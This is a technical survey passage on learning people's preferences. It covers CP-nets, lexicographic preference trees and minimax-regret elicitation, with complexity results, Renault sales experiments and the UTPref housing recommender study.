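Limiting each attribute to one parent doesn't remove the problem either, if the outcomes in a correction can differ in many attributes. Suppose twenty attributes form a chain. Each has a preferred value, but the person cares about it only once the attribute before it has its own preferred value. The robot doesn't know the order of the chain, and there are 20!, or about 2.4 × 10¹⁸, possible orders. Starting from the outcome with no preferred values, attributes can only be improved in the order of the chain. An outcome with exactly ten preferred values therefore dominates the starting outcome only if those ten attributes come first, which is true in one in 184,756 of the possible orders. By denying one such preference at a time, an unhelpful person can force about 185,000 corrections. If the robot could also ask questions, it would need at most 21 corrections and 175 questions.

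### What the proof takes for granted

Real people don't try to keep the robot ignorant, so these numbers are a worst case. The proof also assumes, less obviously, that the robot must state each guess as a CP-net of manageable size.

Suppose the robot instead keeps a list that starts with all 1,023 items that could be among the ten. It predicts a red shirt only when every item on the list is black. Its only possible mistake about the shirt is to predict white when Susan wants red. When that happens, none of the white items in the outfit can be among the ten, so the robot removes them from the list. Each mistake removes at least one item, so the robot can make at most 1,013 mistakes. Yet writing its first guess as a CP-net would require a table with 2¹⁰²³ rules.

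Koriche and Zanuttini extend their result from corrections to wrong predictions, under the same condition. So for Susan's ten garments, the difficulty comes as much from the tables as from the corrections. A designer who wants good predictions and doesn't need a readable network has more options than the theorem suggests.

### How many examples a CP-net needs

The PAC standard assumes random examples and tolerates a small error. It is a fairer test for a program that learns from a traveller's old bookings, because no opponent picks them. Under this standard, the number of examples needed depends mainly on the VC dimension, which Alanazi and colleagues worked out for acyclic CP-nets with swaps as the examples.

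If an attribute can have any number of parents, the VC dimension for n yes/no attributes is 2ⁿ − 1. For twenty attributes that is 1,048,575, the same as for rankings with no structure. A network reaches this number when the first attribute has no parents, the second depends on the first, the third depends on both, and so on. Its tables then have 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 524,288 = 1,048,575 rules, each of which can go either way and can be tested with a single swap.

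When each attribute has at most k parents, the VC dimension for n attributes is at least (n − k)2ᵏ + 2ᵏ − 1. For twenty attributes with at most two parents each, this is 75, counting one rule for the first attribute, two for the second and four for each of the other eighteen. The true value may be higher because a learner can also choose which attributes are the parents. Koriche and Zanuttini had published a different lower bound, which Alanazi and colleagues show is wrong when the limit on parents is large.

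For an error of 5%, dividing by ε gives a rough estimate, up to a constant factor, of 1,500 examples with two parents and 21 million with no limit. Twenty attributes form only about 10.5 million swaps, so the guarantee is useless without a limit on parents. Counting models gives a firmer figure for two parents. Each attribute has 171 possible pairs of parents and 16 ways to fill in a table of four rules, so there are at most (171 × 16)²⁰ networks, and about 3,200 random swaps are enough for 95% confidence.

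But the limit on parents assumes that none of the person's preferences depends on more attributes than the limit allows. If Susan's choice of shirt depends on three other garments and the designer has allowed for only two, no number of examples will produce the right table.

### Finding a network that fits

A few thousand swaps, which are pairs of outcomes that differ in only one attribute, would be enough to learn the preferences, but records of past choices contain very few of them. With twenty yes/no attributes, only about one in 52,000 possible pairs is a swap. Learning becomes computationally hard once the outcomes differ in two attributes. In *Ceteris Paribus Preference Elicitation with Predictive Guarantees*, Dimopoulos, Michael and Athienitou (2009) proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether some acyclic CP-net with at most k parents per attribute implies every comparison in a given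 set. This holds for any k of two or more, even if the outcomes in each comparison differ in at most two attributes.

A swap has only one explanation, that the rule for that attribute in that context favours the winner. A comparison with two differences may have several. Suppose Susan prefers a black jacket with a white shirt to a white jacket with a red shirt. If an improving sequence changes the jacket first, she must prefer the white shirt with a black jacket. If it changes the shirt first, she must prefer the white shirt with a white jacket. Each such comparison adds another choice between explanations, and the rules that explain one comparison may make it impossible to explain another.

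The result also limits PAC learning. Someone with a fast PAC learner for two-parent networks could use it to test whether any such network fits a list of 200 comparisons. They would draw examples at random from the list and set the permitted error below 1/200. A network with an error that small must get all 200 right, so if a fitting network exists, the learner would very probably find one. This would be a fast randomised method for an NP-hard problem, and nobody has one. More data wouldn't help, because the difficulty is computational. Like the fingerprint proof, this argument applies to learners that have to produce a CP-net.

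Dimopoulos and colleagues avoided the difficulty for comparisons they call *transparent*. Roughly, a comparison is transparent if, for every attribute that differs, the winner's value is preferred given the parents' values in at least one of the two outcomes. All swaps are transparent, because the parents have the same values in both outcomes.

With transparent comparisons, a program can build the network one attribute at a time. It tries each permitted set of parents among the attributes it has already placed and keeps one that explains the comparisons. If a suitable network exists, the program can't get stuck, because some remaining attribute always has all its parents in place. It can also fill in a table quickly, because each difference gives a condition with at most two alternatives, "this rule or that rule favours the winner", and there are fast algorithms for solving lists of such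 conditions. But the running time grows as nᵏ, so the method still needs a low limit on the number of parents.

Susan's original network has one comparison that isn't transparent. It ranks a black suit with a white shirt above a white suit with a red shirt. Starting from the white suit, she can improve the outfit by changing to the black jacket, then to the white shirt (because the colours no longer match), and then to the black trousers. But the jacket and trousers match in both outfits, so she doesn't prefer the white shirt in either. The other 23 pairs that the network ranks are all transparent, so the restriction rules out little in this small wardrobe. *Learning Tree-Structured CP-nets with Local Search* (Allen, Siler and Goldsmith, 2017) found that, for yes/no attributes with at most one parent each, the same algorithm succeeds even without transparency.

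### What a choice implies

So far the network has had to imply every choice in the record. This requirement is often too strict, because people also choose between outcomes that their CP-net leaves unranked. Suppose a traveller picks a nonstop, nonrefundable evening flight over a refundable morning flight with a stop, and that their preferences about stops, refunds and departure time don't depend on one another. The network then has no arrows, and it ranks the chosen flight higher only if that flight is better on all three attributes. A program that requires the network to imply this choice will therefore infer that the traveller prefers nonrefundable tickets.

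Lang and Mengin (2009), in *The Complexity of Learning Separable Ceteris Paribus Preferences*, studied three ways a network without arrows can be compatible with a set of choices. The strictest is the one that misreads the traveller. The most lenient is a much more sensible reading of a purchase. It requires only that the network never rank a rejected flight above the chosen one, so at least one of the three differences has to favour the chosen flight.

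The lenient reading is also much harder to compute with. Under the strict reading, the program can take the traveller's preferences directly from the choices and quickly check whether they conflict. Under the lenient one, each choice becomes a condition such as "nonstop is better, or evening is better, or nonrefundable is better". Finding preferences that meet all of these conditions is the Boolean satisfiability problem, which is NP-hard. Lang and Mengin's remaining version, which requires a single complete ranking that agrees with both the network and all the choices, is NP-hard as well. So even with no dependencies to discover, an agent that learns a CP-net from purchases has to choose between a quick method that gets trade-offs wrong and a better one that may take too long.

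### Learning from inconsistent choices

People also contradict themselves. Allen and colleagues cite a study in which consumers ranked ten kinds of sushi and, minutes later, scored them. In 68% of cases the scores implied a different order from the ranking. No CP-net can fit contradictory data exactly, so a practical program looks for one that fits well.

Michael and Papageorgiou (2013), in *An Empirical Investigation of Ceteris Paribus Learnability*, ran the first experiments with the algorithm for transparent comparisons. They also suggested a version for imperfect data, which fills in the tables to explain as many comparisons as possible instead of all of them.

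Allen and colleagues tried local search, in which a program starts with a random network and repeatedly makes small changes to it. They allowed one parent per attribute. With twenty attributes there are about 1.4 × 10³¹ such networks, but only 400 are one step away from the current one. A network gains a point for each comparison it implies and loses one for each it contradicts. The program usually moves to the highest-scoring network one step away, but sometimes picks one of them at random so that it doesn't get stuck on a network that merely scores better than those around it.

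Allen and colleagues tested the program on simulated users with 10, 15 or 20 attributes. For each run, they generated a random network and drew 100 comparisons from it, with a noise rate of 4%, 8% or 16%. They did ten runs for each combination of attribute count and noise rate. On average, the learned networks implied at least 75% as many of the comparisons as the true networks did. They also usually contradicted fewer comparisons than the true networks. Allen and colleagues count this as a success, which is doubtful because a network that contradicts less of the noisy data than the true one does has either fitted some of the noise or left more pairs unranked. The scores also don't measure how well the program would predict a new choice, since they came from the same 100 comparisons it had learned from.

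*Online learning of acyclic conditional preference networks from noisy data* (Labernia, Zanuttini and colleagues, 2017) presents a program that updates its network as it observes swaps. The program learns a group's shared preferences and treats individual differences as noise. Labernia and colleagues proved that the learned network is close to the group's true network, and tested the program on synthetic and real data.

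Gimenez and Mengin (2024), in *Learning Conditional Preference Networks: An Approach Based on the Minimum Description Length Principle*, learn without comparisons, using lists of products that customers bought. They assume that people are more likely to end up with products they rank highly, and look for the network that gives the purchases the shortest descriptions on average. Each description lists only the values that differ from the network's preferred ones. In Susan's wardrobe, "white shirt" is a full description of the black suit with a white shirt, because the network fills in the rest. Finding the best network is again NP-hard, so they use local search too.

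Gimenez and Mengin tested the method on three sets of sales records from the carmaker Renault, learning from 80% of the cars in each and testing on the rest. The program received each test car's features one at a time, in random order, and predicted each feature before receiving it. They also tried dividing the cars into three groups of similar cars and learning a separate network for each group.

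| Cars sold | Attributes | Correct predictions, one network | Correct predictions, three networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27,088 | 48 | 84.7% | 88.4% |
| 14,786 | 44 | 87.2% | 88.9% |
| 17,715 | 87 | 91.1% | 92.8% |

Bayesian networks, which model the probability of each combination of features, did better than CP-nets on the two records with fewer attributes. On the record with 87 attributes, the Bayesian program hadn't finished after 72 hours, while the CP-nets took at most three milliseconds per recommendation.

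These results are much better than the worst-case theorems might suggest, but the task is also easier than learning what Susan likes. The records have no information about the buyers, and few people buy a new car often, so the networks describe buyers as a group. They may also reflect sales patterns more than preferences. Gimenez and Mengin also learned a Bayesian network and turned it into a CP-net by treating the most probable value as the preferred one. Its accuracy was within about one percentage point of their own method's on all three sets of records. They acknowledge that advertising, special offers and unavailable options can lead customers to buy a car that isn't their favourite. Sales records also leave out the cars a customer considered but rejected.

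## Learning priorities from products that customers configured

An online configurator lets a customer build a car feature by feature. If customers browse anonymously, the company knows only which cars they bought, not which ones they considered and rejected. In *Learning Lexicographic Preference Trees from Positive Examples*, Fargier, Gimenez and Mengin (2018) developed a method for learning preferences from such *positive examples*, which are products that people chose, with no information about the alternatives. They tested it on one of the Renault sales records later used to test CP-nets. Their model, a lexicographic preference tree, puts every possible car in a single order, whereas a CP-net leaves many pairs of cars unranked.

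### A tree of priorities

A *lexicographic preference tree* compares two outcomes on the most important attribute and moves to the next only if they tie, much as a dictionary orders words by their first letter and then their second. Booth, Chevaleyre and colleagues (2010), in *Learning conditionally lexicographic preference relations*, give the example of a customer who is buying a computer and prefers any laptop to any desktop. What matters to her next depends on the type:

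| Type | Second priority | Third priority |
|---|---|---|
| Laptop (preferred) | colour: yellow over black | DVD drive: writer over reader |
| Desktop | DVD drive: writer over reader | colour: black over yellow |

Suppose a program has to compare a yellow desktop that has a DVD writer with a black desktop that has only a reader. Both are desktops, so the program follows the desktop branch of the tree to the drive, where the yellow one wins. The program doesn't compare their colours, although black is preferred for desktops. The worst laptop, a black one with a reader, beats every desktop. The tree ranks all eight computers, and comparing any two takes at most one step per attribute, whereas the same comparison can be NP-hard with a CP-net.

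In this tree, the order of importance and the preferred colour are both *conditional*, meaning they depend on the type of computer. If both are *fixed*, the tree has no branches and is a list of attributes with their preferred values. A tree can also have a fixed order of importance and conditional preferences, or the reverse. For twenty yes/no attributes, a list has twenty entries, while a tree that branches at every opportunity has 1,048,575 nodes.

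A list of this kind is equivalent to an additive utility with very unequal weights. With twenty attributes, we can give the most important one a weight of 524,288 and halve the weight for each attribute after it, down to 1. The nineteen smaller weights add up to 524,287, so together they can't outweigh the largest. *Easier, but Not Easy* (2026) also describes lexicographic values as additive values with gaps so large that they eliminate most trade-offs.

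### Learning from what people bought

Fargier and colleagues assume that buyers share a hidden ranking of all possible cars, and that a car higher in the ranking is at least as likely to sell as one below it. The program searches for the tree that ranks the cars in the sales record highest on average.

The program builds the tree from the top. Suppose that of 1,000 cars sold, 650 were diesels with air conditioning, 250 were petrol cars with air conditioning, 50 were diesels without it, and 50 were petrol cars without it. The program takes air conditioning and diesel as the preferred values, because most buyers chose them. If air conditioning matters more than the engine, petrol cars with air conditioning should outsell diesels without it. They do, by 250 to 50, so the program puts air conditioning above the engine. It can then divide the record into cars with and without air conditioning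 and repeat the procedure in each branch. It doesn't split the record if a branch would have too few cars (fewer than twenty in the experiments).

For yes/no attributes, this test amounts to sorting the attributes by how many buyers chose the more popular value. Here 900 buyers chose air conditioning and 700 chose diesel. Fargier and colleagues proved that, when the tree is a simple list, this procedure finds the list with the best possible average rank.

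But the program measures agreement among buyers, which can be very different from importance. If half the buyers insist on an automatic gearbox and the other half insist on a manual one, the gearbox goes to the bottom of the list, even though no buyer would compromise on it. A feature that nobody cares about goes near the top if almost every car has it. An agent that used these priorities to choose a car for one person could therefore compromise on the feature that person cares about most. Grouping buyers with similar cars helps with the gearbox, but not with features that rank high only because most cars have them.

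Fargier and colleagues also proved that the program recovers the hidden ranking exactly if that ranking comes from a tree of the permitted kind and each car appears in the record more often than every car ranked below it. The proof supports the method's logic but has little bearing on real sales. With twenty yes/no attributes, the second condition requires each of the 1,048,576 possible cars to have a different number of sales, which would take at least about 550 billion sales.

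They then tried the program on simulated sales, using hidden trees with ten attributes of two to six values each. They measured the *ranking loss*, which is the number of places lower the average purchase ranks in the learned order than in the true one, divided by the number of possible products. More sales reduced the loss. Pruning branches that added little reduced it further, which suggests that the unpruned trees had fitted some noise. A simple list stopped improving after a while, because the hidden trees had branches that a list can't represent.

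The program predicted each car's features one by one on the Renault record of 27,088 cars with 48 attributes, as the CP-nets later did. With a single tree, it was right 78.2% of the time. Its best result was 88.0%, with three groups of buyers and up to three attributes at each node. Letting attributes share a node also reduced the model from 2,300 nodes to about 90. The best CP-net result was slightly higher, at 88.4%, but the two studies split the cars into training and test sets differently.

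Fargier and colleagues don't compare their trees with any other method, so the 88% is hard to judge. Many features may be so common that they are easy to guess. In the best version, the average car sold ranked in the top 0.0000007%, but that was still around position two million, because 48 yes/no attributes form 281 trillion combinations.

*The complexity of unsupervised learning of lexicographic preferences* (Fargier, Gimenez and colleagues, 2022) gives a formula for how many sales are enough to guarantee a small ranking loss. The number grows only with the logarithm of the number of attributes. For a simple list, roughly 50,000 sales are enough to keep the loss to at most 5% with 95% confidence when there are twenty yes/no attributes, and 80,000 when there are a thousand. But with twenty attributes, a 5% loss could still rank the average purchase about 52,000 places too low. The number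 of sales rises steeply when attributes share nodes. With 48 attributes and up to three at each node, the formula gives more than 17 million, even for a tree without branches. The Renault results suggest that far fewer can be enough in practice.

A program can find the best list quickly by counting and sorting. If attributes can share nodes, the method in the 2022 paper tries every permitted grouping, which takes exponential time. Fargier and colleagues suspect, but haven't proved, that finding the best tree is NP-hard in general.

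### Learning from comparisons

A comparison includes the option that the person rejected, so it can show what one person would give up. Booth and colleagues study how to build a tree from comparisons such as these:

1. a yellow laptop with a writer over a black laptop with a writer
2. a yellow laptop with a writer over a yellow laptop with a reader
3. a yellow desktop with a writer over a black desktop with a reader
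4. a black desktop with a reader over a yellow desktop with a reader
5. a black desktop with a writer over a yellow desktop with a reader

At each node, their program picks any attribute that doesn't contradict the comparisons still undecided. It can start with the type, because both computers in each pair are the same type. Among laptops, it can pick colour next. Among desktops it can't, because the customer chose yellow over black in comparison 3 and black over yellow in comparison 5. It picks the drive instead, which explains both comparisons, and then colour, which explains comparison 4. The result is the tree in the table above.

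This method never reaches a dead end if a suitable tree exists. If an attribute contradicts none of the undecided comparisons, moving it up to the current node produces another tree that fits. The program therefore runs quickly even when the options differ in many attributes. By contrast, finding a CP-net that fits is NP-hard even when the options differ in only two attributes.

However, a tree that fits the comparisons may still be wrong. The comparisons don't show that the customer prefers laptops to desktops, or that colour matters more to her than the drive when she buys a laptop. The program made both choices arbitrarily. Wilson and George (2024), in *Efficient Inference and Computation of Optimal Alternatives for Preference Languages*, are more cautious and draw only the conclusions that hold in every lexicographic model that fits. They consider simple lists. In their example, a traveller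 prefers a daytime KLM flight in economy to a night KLM flight in business, and likes the night flight at least as much as a daytime LAN flight in economy. Every list that fits puts the airline first. An agent can therefore conclude that the traveller would choose a daytime LAN flight in economy over a night LAN flight in business, without knowing whether the time or the class is the reason. They show that a program can draw such conclusions quickly. An agent could use the same method to identify the pairs it still has to ask about.

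The kind of tree makes an enormous difference to the number of examples. For twenty yes/no attributes, the results of Booth and colleagues come to the following:

| Order of importance | Preferred values | Questions needed | VC dimension | Finding a tree that fits every comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fixed | fixed | about 81 | 20 | fast |
| fixed | conditional | 1.05 million | 1,048,575 | fast |
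| conditional | fixed | 770,000 | at least 20 | NP-hard |
| conditional | conditional | 1.8 million | 1,048,575 | fast |

The VC dimension of 20 in the top row comes from earlier work by Michael Schmitt and Laura Martignon. Trees with conditional preferences have the same VC dimension as rankings with no structure, so a modest number of examples can't guarantee a good result. Booth and colleagues point out that decision trees, which sort things into categories, have a similarly high VC dimension but work well in practice.

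Fitting is hard only when the order of attributes is conditional and the preferred values are fixed, because a choice in one branch then restricts all the others. Suppose the program decides, while working on the laptops, that the customer prefers yellow. It must then use the same preference for desktops, even if she always chose black ones. A different order of attributes in the laptop branch might have avoided the problem, but the program can't tell this in advance.

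Learning a simple priority list takes far fewer answers than the roughly 530 that counting suggests for additive weights. An agent can first ask twenty questions, each changing a single attribute, to find the preferred value of every attribute. It can then ask questions in which two attributes differ, such as whether the traveller would rather have a nonstop flight without a refund or a refundable flight with a stop. The answer shows which attribute is more important. The agent can find the whole order by inserting each attribute into a sorted list, which takes at most 69 more questions, or 89 in total. No question has to involve more than two differences. These answers are enough only if the traveller has strict priorities.

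All these methods also assume consistent answers, and one wrong answer can make the program fail. Booth and colleagues show that finding the tree with the fewest errors is NP-hard for every class in the table, including simple lists.

Exact solutions are still possible when there are few attributes. The order of attributes within a group doesn't affect which comparisons the group leaves undecided, so the program in Moussa and Liu's *Learning Optimal and Near-Optimal Lexicographic Preference Lists* (2019) solves the problem once for each group instead of once for each order. Ten attributes have 3.6 million possible orders but only 1,024 possible groups. Moussa and Liu tested the program on simulated comparisons, 15% of which they had reversed to imitate mistakes. A faster program, which at each step adds the attribute that explains the most comparisons, was less accurate. A genetic algorithm,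 which repeatedly shuffles and selects promising lists, came within 1% of the exact method but took longer.

### Partial trees and forests

A complete tree has to rank every pair of outcomes, even when the examples give no evidence about most of them. Liu and Truszczynski (2015), in *Learning Partial Lexicographic Preference Trees over Combinatorial Domains*, introduced trees that can leave attributes out. If two outcomes agree on every attribute in a branch, the tree treats them as equally good. The paper gives fast learning algorithms where possible, but when the comparisons are inconsistent, finding a tree that fits as many as possible is NP-hard, whether importance and preferences are each fixed or conditional.

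Liu and Truszczynski (2016), in *Learning Partial Lexicographic Preference Trees and Forests over Multi-Valued Attributes*, tested how much accuracy a fast, step-by-step program loses compared with an exact one on twelve public datasets, each with at most ten attributes. When the programs learned simple lists from 250 training comparisons, the fast one came within two percentage points of the exact one on ten of the datasets. It did much worse on the other two, scoring 70.3% to the exact program's 84.8% on mushrooms and 79.6% to its 87.0% on radar signals.

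They also combined many trees into a *forest*. They learned 5,000 trees, each from 50 randomly chosen comparisons, and let them vote on each new pair. Because each tree needed so few comparisons, the exact method became practical. The table gives the share of new comparisons that the models predicted correctly on five of the datasets, after training on 70% of the comparisons or samples from them:

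| Dataset | Simple list, fast method | Fully conditional tree, fast method | Forest of simple lists, exact method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car evaluations | 85.8% | 86.0% | 89.2% |
| German credit | 74.3% | 75.7% | 77.9% |
| Nursery applications | 92.9% | 93.0% | 94.0% |
| Mushrooms | 71.6% | 76.6% | 90.2% |
| Wine | 95.5% | 97.8% | 96.9% |

Fully conditional trees beat the simple list on all twelve datasets, by 0.1 to 5 points. The exact forest also beat the simple list on every dataset. Decision trees usually predicted better than single lexicographic trees, but rarely by more than three points.

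These figures aren't evidence about how people choose, because the datasets don't contain anyone's choices. Liu and Truszczynski created the comparisons from categories, for example by treating every edible mushroom as preferable to every poisonous one. The categories for wine and vehicle outlines have no natural order, so they chose an order arbitrarily.

A forest can represent some trade-offs that a single tree can't. Suppose one tree puts price first, another puts stops first and a third puts refunds first. A flight that is worse on price but better on stops and refunds wins by two votes to one. But majority votes can form a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. Liu and Truszczynski constructed their datasets so that this couldn't happen, but an agent with a real customer couldn't rely on that. The agent would also have to find the forest's most preferred outcome, which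 Liu and Truszczynski (2018) address in *Preference learning and optimization for partial lexicographic preference forests over combinatorial domains*.

### Do people refuse to trade?

The main objection to lexicographic trees is that no gain on less important attributes can make up for a loss on the most important one. For example, an agent that puts price first would buy a ticket with a twenty-hour layover to save one cent.

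One possible repair is to ignore small differences. *An analysis of machine learning approaches for enhancing decision-making in complex discrete choice tasks* (2026) includes such a rule, called a lexicographic semiorder, among those it uses to simulate people's choices. But this kind of rule can produce circular preferences too. Suppose a traveller picks the cheaper ticket unless the prices differ by less than $20, in which case they pick the shorter journey. They would choose a 25-hour journey for $515 over a 30-hour one for $500, and a 20-hour journey for $530 over the 25-hour one. Yet they would choose the $500 ticket over the $530 one, because those prices differ by $30.

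Another fix is to let attributes share a level of importance, as in the Renault trees with three attributes at a node and the hierarchical models in *On Middle Grounds for Preference Statements* (2025). The model can then represent trade-offs between attributes at the same level, such as price and journey time. But a Renault-style node has to rank every combination of its attributes' values, so a node with twenty prices and twenty journey times would have 400 combinations to rank. A utility function with suitable weights can represent such trade-offs more compactly.

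The evidence that people decide lexicographically is thinner than the literature on these trees implies. Fargier and colleagues call the trees "generally an accurate representation of human behaviours" and cite a 1996 paper by the psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein. That paper used computer simulations to test how well simple rules answer factual questions, such as which of two German cities is larger. It shows that looking at one cue at a time can work well, but not that people refuse to trade one thing they want for another. The psychologist Amos Tversky's 1972 theory of "elimination by aspects" is more relevant, because it describes people discarding options that lack some desired feature, then picking another feature and repeating. But the feature they start with can vary between occasions, so the theory doesn't imply a fixed order of priorities.

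*Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (Fossemò, Mignosi and colleagues, 2026) offers some more direct evidence. The researchers asked 54 people to rank Italian recipes and trained a neural network on each person's answers. The networks predicted 82.7% of held-out comparisons correctly on average, but nobody could read a person's tastes from them. So the researchers used another program to learn logical rules that imitate the ten most accurate networks. Each rule rewards or penalises a feature, such as vegetables or stewing, and has a priority level. To compare two recipes, the program adds up each recipe's scores at the highest level and goes to the next level only if the totals tie, so features can trade off within a level but not between levels.

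With at most five rules, the program agreed with a network on about 70% of recipe pairs. Agreement rose to 98% when the program had to explain only a single prediction, using pairs very similar to the one being predicted. That task is much easier because nearly all of those pairs can have the same answer. The resulting explanation may also not show what the person would choose among quite different recipes.

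Fossemò and colleagues also trained rules directly on people's answers, without using a network. The best version correctly predicted 77.5% of held-out comparisons, which suggests that a few priorities can capture much of a person's taste in food. But the rules allowed some trade-offs, so the result doesn't show that people have strict priorities. Learning the rules took about 43 hours on average, even with only 157 comparisons per person.

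## A housing recommender that asks only what the decision needs

An agent helping a student find somewhere to live only has to find a good flat among those on the market, so it doesn't need to learn all of the student's preferences, which can take hundreds of answers. Darius Braziunas applied this idea during a doctorate at the University of Toronto, in a system called UTPref that helped students find rental housing. UTPref kept a deliberately incomplete model of each student's utility. It recommended the flat that would disappoint the student least, given the gaps in the model, and asked more questions to improve the recommendation. Braziunas and Boutilier (2010) tested it with 40 users in *Assessing regret-based preference elicitation with the UTPREF recommendation system*.

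### Utility in small groups of attributes

UTPref's model was a *generalized additive utility*, which is a sum of terms that each depend on a small group of attributes. The groups can overlap. For a flat, the utility might be:

u(x) = u₁(distance, parking) + u₂(parking, rent) + u₃(furnished)

If every group contains one attribute, this is an ordinary additive utility. Putting all the attributes in a single group lets the model represent any utility function, but it then needs a separate number for every outcome. Useful models lie in between. *Preference Elicitation with Subjective Features* (Boutilier, 2009) describes a car-rental test in which 26 attributes formed 61 billion configurations. The model had 36 groups of at most five attributes each and needed only 150 numbers.

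*Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (Braziunas and Boutilier, 2012; first presented in 2007) states the exact condition in terms of gambles. For the diner who likes white wine with fish soup and red wine with vegetable soup, suppose one gamble gives equal chances of the two good pairings and another gives equal chances of the two bad ones. Each soup and each wine has a 50% chance in both gambles, so an additive utility has to rate the gambles equally. A generalized additive utility has to rate two gambles equally only if they give the same chances to every combination within each group of attributes. With soup and wine in one group, it can rate the first gamble higher.

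### Choosing with the least possible regret

The *regret* of taking flat x when flat x′ was available is u(x′) − u(x), the utility lost by the choice. An agent that doesn't know u exactly can calculate the largest regret x could cause, over every available flat x′ and every utility function that fits the user's answers so far. Under the *minimax regret* rule, the agent picks the flat for which this maximum is smallest.

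Suppose the agent scores three flats from 0 to 1 for closeness to campus and for cheapness. The student's utility for a flat is w times its closeness score plus (1 − w) times its cheapness score, and earlier answers show that w is between 0.3 and 0.8.

| Flat | Closeness | Cheapness | Utility | Worst case | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 0 | w | w is 0.3 and Y was better | 0.4 |
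| Y | 0 | 1 | 1 − w | w is 0.8 and X was better | 0.6 |
| Z | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | w is 0.8 and X was better | 0.2 |

The agent recommends Z. Whatever the student's true weight, Z is at most 0.2 worse than the best of the three flats, on a scale where 1 is a flat with perfect scores and 0 is a flat with the lowest possible scores.

A more cautious rule, called maximin, picks the option with the highest guaranteed utility. Boutilier compares the two rules in an example with three decisions and three possible utility functions:

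| | D1 | D2 | D3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under utility function 1 | 8 | 7 | 2 |
| Under utility function 2 | 2 | 7 | 2 |
| Under utility function 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Guaranteed utility | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Maximum regret | 5 | 1 | 6 |

Maximin picks D3, which could leave the user with a utility of 2 when 8 was available. Minimax regret picks D2, whose utility is never more than 1 below the best available. Neither rule requires probabilities for the utility functions, whereas a Bayesian method has to start by assuming some.

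### What to ask next

Boutilier reports good results from a simple strategy of asking the user to compare the recommended option with the rival that causes its maximum regret. In the example, the agent asks whether the student prefers Z or X. If the answer is X, w is at least 0.6 and X is the best flat. If the answer is Z, w is at most 0.6 and Z's maximum regret falls to 0.1.

This remaining regret comes from Y, so the agent next asks the student to choose between Z and Y. If the student prefers Z again, w is at least 0.4, and Z's maximum regret is zero. The agent can then recommend Z without knowing whether the student cares more about closeness or cheapness, because Z is the best of the three flats for every w between 0.4 and 0.6.

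The agent can also stop earlier. *RIGA* (2023) describes a procedure in which the system asks questions until the minimax regret drops below a tolerance, and a tolerance of zero guarantees the best option. A student willing to lose up to 0.15 would need to answer only the first question.

An agent that shows several flats at once can use the display as a question. Viappiani and Boutilier (2020), in *On the Equivalence of Optimal Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Query Sets*, studied when the best set of options to recommend is also the best set to ask about, if the agent looks only one question ahead. With the three flats, the best pairs to recommend are also the best pairs to ask about. A student who can choose from X and Z, or from X and Y, loses at most 0.1, while one who can choose only from Y and Z may lose 0.2. The maximum regrets are the same if the agent treats the choice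 as an answer and then makes a new recommendation.

Braziunas and Boutilier cite evidence that people can't meaningfully compare outcomes with more than five or six attributes, so they ask mostly about one group of attributes at a time. But in the flat model above, parking belongs to two groups, so how much it matters can depend on the rent. A question about distance and parking has to fix the rent at some reference level, such as the local average, or the answer will be ambiguous.

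Braziunas and Boutilier use four kinds of question, which would look like this for a flat:

| Kind | Example |
|---|---|
| Local comparison | At average rent, would you rather live near campus without parking or far away with it? |
| Local bound | At average rent, would you rather live near campus without parking, or take a gamble with a 60% chance of living near campus with parking and a 40% chance of living far away without it? |
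| Anchor comparison | Would you rather have a flat near campus with parking that is otherwise ordinary, or a furnished flat that is otherwise ordinary? |
| Anchor bound | Would you rather have a flat near campus with parking that is otherwise ordinary, or a gamble with a 70% chance of the best possible flat and a 30% chance of the worst? |

The local questions measure preferences within a group, all else equal. The anchor questions are about complete flats and put the groups on a common scale. Even specifying every number exactly would take only two anchor utilities per group, so most of the questions can be local. The gambles provide cardinal information, but each yes or no only narrows the range of a number. Students never have to name the probability at which they would be indifferent, which would be much harder.

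### Searching among billions of options

With 100 listings, the agent can calculate the largest possible regret for each of the 9,900 ordered pairs. It can't do that with 61 billion cars, each of which could have infinitely many utilities. Boutilier describes *constraint generation*, a method that starts with a few rivals and utilities and adds others when they turn out to matter.

Suppose the agent starts with one case, in which w is 0.3 and the rival is Y. The best choice against that case is Y, with no regret. The agent then searches for the worst case for Y, which is X with w at 0.8 and a regret of 0.6, and adds it to the list. Against the two cases together, X has a maximum regret of 0.4, Y has 0.6 and Z has 0.2, so the agent switches to Z. It searches for the worst case for Z and finds a regret of 0.2, no higher than Z's regret on the cases already listed, so it stops. The result is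 exact even with only two cases, because adding more could only raise the maximum regrets of X and Y, which are already higher than Z's.

Each of the two steps is a search over all the options. The program describes a car by yes/no variables for its features and passes the problem to an integer programming solver, which can discard huge numbers of configurations without examining them individually. Integer programming is NP-hard in general, but solvers often handle practical cases well.

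### The trial with forty users

Braziunas and Boutilier wanted to know whether UTPref finds good flats, whether people understand and accept minimax regret, and whether questions that strictly follow the theory produce more accurate models. Boutilier's 2009 talk summarises a user study with Braziunas, then under review, that is almost certainly this one.

According to Boutilier, users reached near-optimal choices with much less time and effort than searching a small database took. They found minimax regret understandable and reasonably intuitive, and were very satisfied with the process. They accepted some kinds of question more readily than others. Boutilier doesn't say which, but Braziunas and Boutilier had expected comparisons to be easier than gambles.

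The comparison with ordinary searching is the most persuasive result, because people need help least with a small database, which they can read through themselves. But Boutilier's summary gives no figures, so it's hard to judge how close a "near-optimal" flat was to the best one.

Boutilier also concluded that additive models are not realistic and that the methods for eliciting generalized additive models soundly are "overkill". Together these suggest that designers should let attributes interact but can ask about them in plainer terms than the theory requires.

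### Features that the catalogue lacks

A regret calculation covers only the attributes in the model. Boutilier points out that people often care about features they define for themselves. One buyer may judge a car's safety by its airbags and crash ratings, another by its brakes and tyres. In Boutilier's model, a car that meets the user's definition gets a bonus added to its utility from catalogue features. The agent can ask "Do you consider this to be a safe car?" and compute maximum regret over all the definitions that are still possible.

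The agent often doesn't need to learn the whole definition of a feature like "safe". If the bonus for safety is 2 and one car beats all the others by at least 3 on its catalogue features, that car is the best choice whatever the user means by "safe". The method doesn't work for features that nobody can define in terms of the catalogue, and Boutilier gives "cute" as an example.

### One wrong answer

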